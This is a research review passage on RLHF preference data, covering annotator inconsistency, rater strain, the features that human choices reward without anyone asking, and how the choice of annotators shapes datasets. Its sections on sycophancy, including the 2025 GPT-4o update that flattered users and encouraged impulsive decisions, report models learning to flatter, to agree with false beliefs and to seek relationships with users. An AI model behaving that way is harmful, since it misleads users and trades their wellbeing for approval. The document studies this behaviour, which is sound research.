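Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artifacts, a person gave a score of 47 to a reply that merely repeated their question, but elsewhere scored the same reply 1.

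Forty-four cases are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Every selected case had a gap of at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of contradictions, not of all ratings. The researchers also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but they had used the content to tell the categories apart, so their method largely guaranteed this result.

The 44 cases may not all involve ratings from different times. Some of the prompts read like mid-conversation remarks, such as one that begins "I disagree" and discusses the leaders of insurrections. A participant is unlikely to have typed that in two separate conversations. In later turns, both answers came from the same model, so some of the pairs may be identical answers that appeared together. Scoring identical answers differently would still be odd, but it would not show that a preference had changed over time.

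### Effects on harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' contradictions in PluriHarms do not average out, as random ones might. They split annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on a 0-to-100 scale. The correlation between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

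In the paper's abstract, the 13 points are the shift produced by filtering, but in the analysis they are the difference between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only half that difference, about 6.6 points. Removing people at random would also have produced some of the changed verdicts, since it can tip a close vote.

Consistent annotators may have given higher harm ratings for another reason. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so she will look very consistent even if she barely distinguishes between prompts. A filter for consistency will keep her, and could remove an annotator who distinguishes between prompts more carefully and uses the whole scale. The correlation alone does not show which group's ratings are closer to what people really think about harm.

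Ghafouri and colleagues found no simple way to screen annotators for inconsistency in advance. Annotators' demographics, ideology, psychological traits and behaviour explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several rival explanations for their results. They take most seriously the argument that existing statistical tools can already handle inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry model allows for people contradicting themselves some of the time. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and the researchers agree that training on that preference can be defensible.

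Purely random answers weaken a reward model's preference but, given enough data, don't reverse it. Suppose that 80% of the annotators who have a view prefer A to B, but half of all answers come from people with no view, who pick at random. A then wins 65% of the comparisons, and its lead over B in the reward model's scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62.

People with no opinion do not always pick at random, though. They might favour whichever response comes first, or react to a word in the prompt. Developers could account for such habits by adding parameters for each annotator and each item to a noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model does not distinguish between kinds of response that need different remedies, such as dropping non-attitudes but redesigning questions that invite constructed preferences. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards permissive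 ratings, which a standard noise model does not predict. This second point is less convincing, because a parameter for each annotator could represent someone who rates everything as less harmful. However, the parameter would not show whether that person holds a permissive view or has no view.

Inattention is a simpler explanation. The researchers answer that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content, and persisted among people who passed attention checks. Someone who passes an attention check may still hurry through a greeting. The researchers accept that their tests cost money, that human feedback may become less central to training, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data developers use or how much they affect the resulting models. They suggest starting by repeating or rewording a few items. Most preference datasets do not allow this check, because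 the same person rarely rates the same response twice.

### Annotators' passing states

Averaging would not remove errors that push many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause such errors, because people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain might come from another job, such as labelling violent content for the same company, or build up as the annotator compares responses to prompts about abuse and self-harm.

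A hypothetical example with modest numbers illustrates how strain can affect annotators' choices. Suppose annotators would normally split evenly between a comforting response and a more measured one. If 20% of the choices come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting response, the split becomes 53–47 in its favor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. With InstructGPT's small KL penalty coefficient (β), even this small gap would multiply the odds of the comforting response by about 400 at the theoretical optimum.

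Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect, because they would increase the uncertainty around the average shift without changing the average itself. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they give only as much statistical precision as about 48 independent annotators.

So far this is a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that people who compare chatbot responses undergo such a change, or that it has affected any particular model. Their most direct prediction is that annotators should prefer validating responses more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Only companies with records of individual annotators could check this.

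Outsiders could partly test the other predictions by examining finished models. The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. Models trained under different annotation conditions should differ most on the emotional prompts. There, an affected model should also devote more of its response to validation before redirecting the user. In borderline cases, such as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, it should tend to respond with supportive conversation rather than a formulaic refusal. However, a company could produce the same pattern deliberately by training its model to be emotionally engaging. Timestamps on the annotators' choices would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed preferences drifting during a work shift even after accounting for changes in topic and instructions.

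### Making choices fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose in the way a formula assumes, rather than looking for a formula that better describes how people choose. Their participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One formula scores a path by the points the vehicle collects. Another scores it by how far the vehicle's moves fall short of the best possible ones, so a path that heads efficiently for the destination gets credit even if it ends before arriving.

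When the screen showed participants the relevant quantity for each path, their choices fitted the corresponding formula better. Teaching them to calculate the quantity had the same effect, though each group had only ten people. When participants moved on to a different game, the training still shifted choices towards the simpler, points-based formula but not towards the other one, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired people out. Rewording the question "Which path do you prefer?" is the easiest of these changes to make, but it had a reliable effect only for some formulas in some settings.

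Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had told participants how many points everything was worth, so they could check whether choices that fit a formula better led to a better reward model, and often they did. Chatbot developers have no such standard to check against, because nobody can tell an annotator how many points honesty is worth compared with kindness. Training their annotators to apply a formula could therefore make choices more consistent while revealing less about the annotators themselves. The researchers also note that the differences between their formulas mostly disappear when people judge single responses, as they do in most language-model training, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

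### When past choices predict new ones

Choices can still carry a good deal of information. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, compares people's past choices with their written descriptions as guides for an AI agent. In the experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. They later made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, saw a person's first 13 choices, and another saw the written instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus payment, so people had good reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

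The agent given past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent given written instructions predicted 71%. An agent given no information about the person predicted 65%. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same past choices, reached 75%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to detect departures from textbook rationality. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%.

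Much of the difference seems to arise because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's first 13 choices, an agent following them reached 73% accuracy. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those people wrote themselves. People leave things out. For example, a traveller might ask an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and forget to rule out a very long layover. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted their choices better, which is not reliably more than chance.

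These results count against the idea that people make up all their choices on the spot. If the first 13 choices had been mostly non-attitudes, they would have been of little use in predicting the next 13. But lotteries are an unusually favourable case for revealed preference. People see the prizes and odds on the screen, so they don't have to estimate them, and they are unlikely to disagree about what a dollar is. They also choose for themselves and may receive the result. An annotator comparing two answers to a question about abortion has to decide what makes an answer good, usually for somebody else, and doesn't bear the consequences.

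The experiment also treats people's later choices as the right answer. This makes sense for predicting which lottery someone will pick. But suppose a person writes that she wants to gamble less and then keeps gambling. An agent that copies her choices will score higher than one that follows her instructions, although the instructions may describe her values better. Moral values are often like this, because people don't always live up to their standards. A lottery task can show that people find a trade-off easier to make than to describe, but not whether to believe someone's choices or her principles when the two conflict.

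Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge. They suggest further work on settings where this is likely, for instance because people give in to immediate rewards or want to look good. Even with lotteries, an agent given a person's past choices and an agent given the person's instructions disagreed about a quarter of the time. When a single agent received both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%.

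## What annotators' choices reward without anyone asking for it

Even a careful annotator with settled views can teach a reward model something she didn't intend. The model learns from any consistent difference between the responses she chose and the ones she rejected, whether or not that difference affected her decision.

### How an unnamed feature gains weight

In the simplest case, part of a response's score is a weight w multiplied by the amount of some feature f, such as length. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each comparison changes the weight in proportion to:

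(1 − probability the model gave to the choice) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

If the chosen response has more of the feature, the weight goes up, and it goes up further if the model had predicted that the other response would win.

Suppose annotators always pick the more accurate of two answers, and that answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that could measure length but not accuracy would learn to give the longer answer a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. It would give the same bonus to an answer padded with filler. Real reward models can detect some signs of accuracy, so they would give length a smaller bonus.

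Something similar seems to have happened in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, holding length constant. They read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to someone who wants a more environmentally friendly house.

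### What different datasets reward

Movva and colleagues identified features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each pair of responses in seven datasets, they computed the difference between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expressed each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that also fit new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen.

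In HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, as a developer would hope. But expressing uncertainty or deflecting also lowered it, which could teach a model to sound sure of itself when it shouldn't. PRISM participants marked down responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points) and those that asserted a definite one (−8).

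In users' votes on Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters preferred the model that complied. To test the effect of these votes, Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original data and others on data in which they had swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these comparisons. Changing this fairly small group of votes raised accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, while performance on other tests stayed about the same.

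Annotators can name some of what drives their choices. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of the explanations that some annotators wrote matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so a good part of what reward models learn has no label yet.

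An annotator's choice can reward only features that differ between the responses. If both responses take a secular view of a moral question, for example, a reward model can't learn anything about religious values from the choice. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used a single model instructed to express diverse values, and its responses differed more in content.

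### Intended and unintended features in a reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs by comparing two versions of an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. OpenAssistant had trained the earlier version on comparisons of web answers, summaries and responses to instructions, and the later one on those plus HH-RLHF.

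Revel and colleagues called helpfulness and harmlessness "target features", because the creators of HH-RLHF wanted models to learn them. They called 17 other features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler features", which a model might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had, and the researchers regressed each version's scores on those features, much as Chen and colleagues later did with PRISM ratings. A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the score when the prompt and the other features are held fixed. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, in a version whose scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. It lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still a clear bonus. The earlier version had also learned its penalty for harmlessness by accident, perhaps because refusals had looked like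 failures to follow instructions.

"Spoiler" is a loose label. The list also includes breaking privacy, which the later version penalised, and few developers would want to correct that.

The later version of the reward model gave the higher score to the response people had chosen in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". They include 8% of pairs that the earlier version had scored correctly. Much of the disagreement could come from noisy choices rather than from a model that won't learn, as the term suggests. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it found one, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions had scored correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had got wrong. The later version's 74% accuracy is also close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors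 agreed with one another. Still, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share biases that people don't have.

To test whether style alone could change the result, the researchers had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a reliable effect. The odds of the reward model newly scoring the rejected response higher rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. The effect is small, but a more positive tone would not have made the rejected response more helpful or less harmful.

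### Priorities among written principles

Annotators' choices sometimes rank goals that the developer wanted but did not rank. For example, a developer may write that a model should be helpful and avoid harm without saying which comes first. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) worked out the order implied by people's choices in two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

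GPT-4o compared the responses in each pair against 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle, it judged which response followed it better, if either did. If at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, the better response was clear from the principles. If no principle favoured either response, the principles gave no basis for choosing. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses, and the annotator's choice showed which principle took priority.

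For any two principles, Buyl and colleagues calculated the share of conflicts in which the annotator sided with the first. They then found the set of weights that best predicted all these shares:

P(annotator sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w(c) − w(d))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. If "reject cruelty" won 80% of its conflicts with "be helpful", its weight would be about 1.39 higher than that of "be helpful". No principle in HH-RLHF won every time, but the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense in data about avoiding harm.

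Even when the principles favoured one response, people chose the other in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong because a single principle can decide a pair if the other 20 are neutral, and the annotator may have cared about something not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response followed a principle. When GPT-4o chose between the HH-RLHF responses itself, it went against the principles in only 0.65% of these cases, but it was being compared with its own judgements.

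The researchers compared orders of priority by measuring the share of principle pairs that two annotators, human or AI, ranked differently. The scale runs from 0% for the same order to 100% for the reverse. Two reward models they trained on HH-RLHF differed from the human order on 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs. The language models they then trained with those reward models differed on 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly more than before that training.

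This looks like a failure to pass people's priorities from the reward model to the language model, but the test may underrate the language models. Buyl and colleagues asked the models which of two responses was better and did not examine what the models wrote. When the principles settled which response was better, the worse of the two models, based on Llama 3 8B, chose the other response 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. It may simply have been bad at comparing responses.

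### What training on PRISM changed

Testing models in conversation avoids that problem. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% in the two years since the first study, but what participants said they wanted had changed much less. When they reread the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

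Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' choices pooled together
- a personalised version, which also learned a small set of numbers for each participant
- an unmodified Llama model with a written profile of the participant in its prompt

The two trained versions used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model. On each of four topics, participants wrote an opening message and picked the best of four answers. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

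In the opening choices, people picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the model with a profile 17.7%. After the full conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.78 points above the unmodified one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on what other people had chosen.

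Length is a large part of what annotators' choices reward without anyone asking for it. People had rewarded longer answers in the original PRISM data, and the trained models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an opening answer by 1.57. If that effect is constant, an answer 300 characters longer than an otherwise similar one has a 79% chance of being chosen over it (odds of 1.57³, or about 3.9 to 1). Participants chose among four answers, and against three such rivals the longer answer's chance would be about 56%.

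An extra 300 characters would roughly double the length of the unmodified model's average answer. The actual difference of 49 characters would multiply the odds of being chosen by about 1.25. The odds of being chosen over the unmodified model were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised model, so length could account for most of the pooled model's lead in the opening choices. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage and the pooled model's advantage shrank much more, though these results are still associations.

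Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for four traits from 1 to 10. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, such as by claiming shared experiences. The table compares the trained models with the other two and gives each trait's effect on ratings when the other traits and length stay fixed. The last column multiplies these two numbers.

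| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per point of the trait | Change × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect | – |

Concrete, tailored answers therefore raised ratings more than flattery or friendliness did. But the training did not separate them, and it increased relationship-seeking the most even though people rewarded it less than the other two. Ratings are also only one measure of preference. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for each model agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. Ratings and other explicit judgements agreed with behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among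 four models.

Given this low agreement, a developer who trained on engagement would often reward a different model from the one users say they prefer. The ratings could still be right, since a user may write more to a model because it has misunderstood her, or may start with whichever panel catches her eye.

### How much sycophancy is in the data

Researchers had suspected for several years that preference data teaches models to flatter. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features,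 though not always the top one. People also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Agreeing with a user isn't always flattery, though, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated flattery from warranted agreement by having an AI grader judge how far a response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

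| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, because the preference for agreement is modest and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In Arena, however, voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about morals or relationships, perhaps because voters were often judging answers to their own messages. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in those cases.

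A reward model may learn to reward agreement in general even when the agreement in its training data is appropriate, because if users are mostly right, annotators will mostly choose answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Training can also enlarge a modest preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if, among the responses the starting model already produces, those that agree tend to get higher reward. In the simplest case, all responses that agree with a false belief get one score and all that correct it get a lower one. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of agreement then grow by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores, as in the earlier 60–40 example.

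In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. Suppose a reward model gave agreement a general bonus of that size, and the starting model endorsed a user's false claim 10% of the time. If training penalized departures from the starting model ten times as strongly as InstructGPT did, the trained model would endorse the claim about 40% of the time.

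If a model never endorses a user's false claim before this kind of training, it won't learn to, because the training can only reweight responses the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues note that this largely protects a model that is confident of the facts. But under strong optimisation, a few agreeable responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, agreement often scored higher than correction, and the difference in scores predicted whether models became more or less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had found more mixed results when they optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

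Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training it with rubrics that de-emphasised them. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. In PRISM-X, users simulated by GPT-4o rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as the real participants did.

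### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model's memory of users' earlier conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Nobody had asked for flattery, and OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged it.

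The same kind of feedback then helped the update pass its checks. OpenAI tried the new model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

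OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment. Because the company changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The failed checks are better documented. A test that relies on people's immediate reactions is unlikely to find a fault that those reactions helped produce.

### Ratings over four weeks

A longer trial can show whether people keep liking what they choose at first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama 3.1 70B that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They controlled the warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked with their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

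After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Ratings had fallen slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the others. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers train on overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run.

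The early ratings favored the warm models, and people still found them somewhat more engaging after a month. But the ratings didn't capture other effects. People using the warm models felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. For 23% of all participants, attachment rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

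Yet the warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, even as people came to enjoy them less and want AI companionship more. "What people want in the long run" could therefore mean several things. A reward model trained on choices from single conversations would have data only from the early stage, when the warm models appealed most.

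## How the choice of annotators changes the data

A developer who hires different people to compare the same responses may get different preference data. How much this matters depends partly on how well annotators' demographics predict their choices, and partly on whether models trained on different groups' choices behave differently. Demographics predict individual choices poorly, but small differences between groups can still affect a reward model because it learns from averages.

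### The people who trained InstructGPT

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues published a demographic survey of the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Judging from the percentages, only 18 or 19 of about 40 contractors answered. Just over half of these described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% (four people) each. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. OpenAI had used a different group of labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The 21 who answered a similar survey were more likely to be White and American.

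OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned the tastes of particular contractors by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the contractors shared. But OpenAI had recruited all five groups in the same way and given them the same instructions, so the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people recruited or instructed differently.

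### Differences between groups

Researchers often find that groups of annotators differ in how they rate offensive or unsafe text. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how strongly annotators' characteristics were associated with how offensive they found those five. It converts the published gaps for gender and race into approximate correlations so that everything is on one scale.

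| Characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.16 | 2–3% |
| Being Black rather than White | 0.10 | 1% |

Annotators' attitudes explained far more about the offensiveness ratings than their gender or race did. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59.

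The attitudes also predicted ratings much better than the stated priorities in PRISM did. One reason may be that the questions were so close to the task. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Someone who denies that inequality is unlikely to be offended by that post. Averaging each person's ratings over five posts also removes some noise. In a second study, where 173 people rated a more varied set of 571 posts, the associations with racist beliefs and with concern about hate speech were in the same direction.

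Conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A developer who hired more conservatives would therefore get lower toxicity ratings for the first kind of post and higher ratings for the second.

Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used automatic toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. This does not prove that such people labelled its training data, since a detector that relies on swearwords would also miss politely worded prejudice.

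Comparisons between groups are easier to interpret when everyone rates the same material. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. After removing 19 raters for careless work, the researchers compared how much members of each racial or ethnic group agreed with one another. By one measure, Latino raters agreed significantly more than the others. By two other measures, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. It is hard to say which group agreed most about safety, because each had only 13 to 25 people and the measures produced different results.

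In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from nearly 1,500 people. They found that annotators' backgrounds influenced their decisions in all four of its tasks, which include rating how offensive comments are and how polite emails are. They argue that in the more subjective tasks, these disagreements between annotators reflect valid differences in views, not mistakes.

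### From a group average to one person

A real difference between groups may not help much in predicting what one member will do. Suppose annotators over 50 give an email an average politeness score of 60 out of 100, and younger annotators give it 55. With 1,000 people in each group, the five-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is 20 points.

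Knowing an annotator's age group barely helps a developer predict that annotator's score. If the developer guesses 57.5 for everybody, the typical error is 20.2 points, and using the age group reduces it to 20.0. If the developer picks one older and one younger annotator at random, the older one will give the higher score only about 57% of the time. Knowing an annotator's usual score would reduce the typical error much more, to about 14 points, if half of the variation within each age group comes from some people consistently scoring higher than others.

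Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found much the same pattern in real data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators gave 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of each text, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number unique to them, or both.

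When the test used new texts but the same annotators, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics hardly helped.

The model seems to have used demographic profiles to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Demographics helped most for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent benefit for those with common combinations.

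Three of the five datasets came from POPQUORN and DICES, so the same ratings can provide evidence that groups differ and that demographics predict little. The politeness example shows that both can be true. Orlikowski and colleagues studied only American annotators and four attributes, and they note that Fleisig and colleagues had found demographics more useful than ID numbers in 2023. In that study, though, adding ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM, in which demographic details slightly lowered accuracy, is consistent with the view that demographics predict little.

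Nationality may be more informative than age or gender. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess a person's country from their answers to an international survey of values, using data from 500 people in five countries. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifier saw all of a person's answers, and small differences add up over many questions, so a person's country could still be a weak predictor of any one answer.

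Group effects can also depend on which members of a group the researchers recruit. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for effects of annotators' characteristics in D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from several countries. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves, one pattern among Egyptian annotators appeared in only one half. A developer who had recruited only the Egyptian annotators from that half might have concluded that the pattern reflected how Egyptians in general view abusive language.

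### Who raises which topics

Annotators also affect preference data by choosing what to talk about. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had joined through a waitlist. The first people on the waitlist were OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so Kirk and colleagues could compare the topics that different groups raised.

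The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with each demographic characteristic, controlling for whether participants had been told to discuss something controversial or personal. About 11% of the estimates were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

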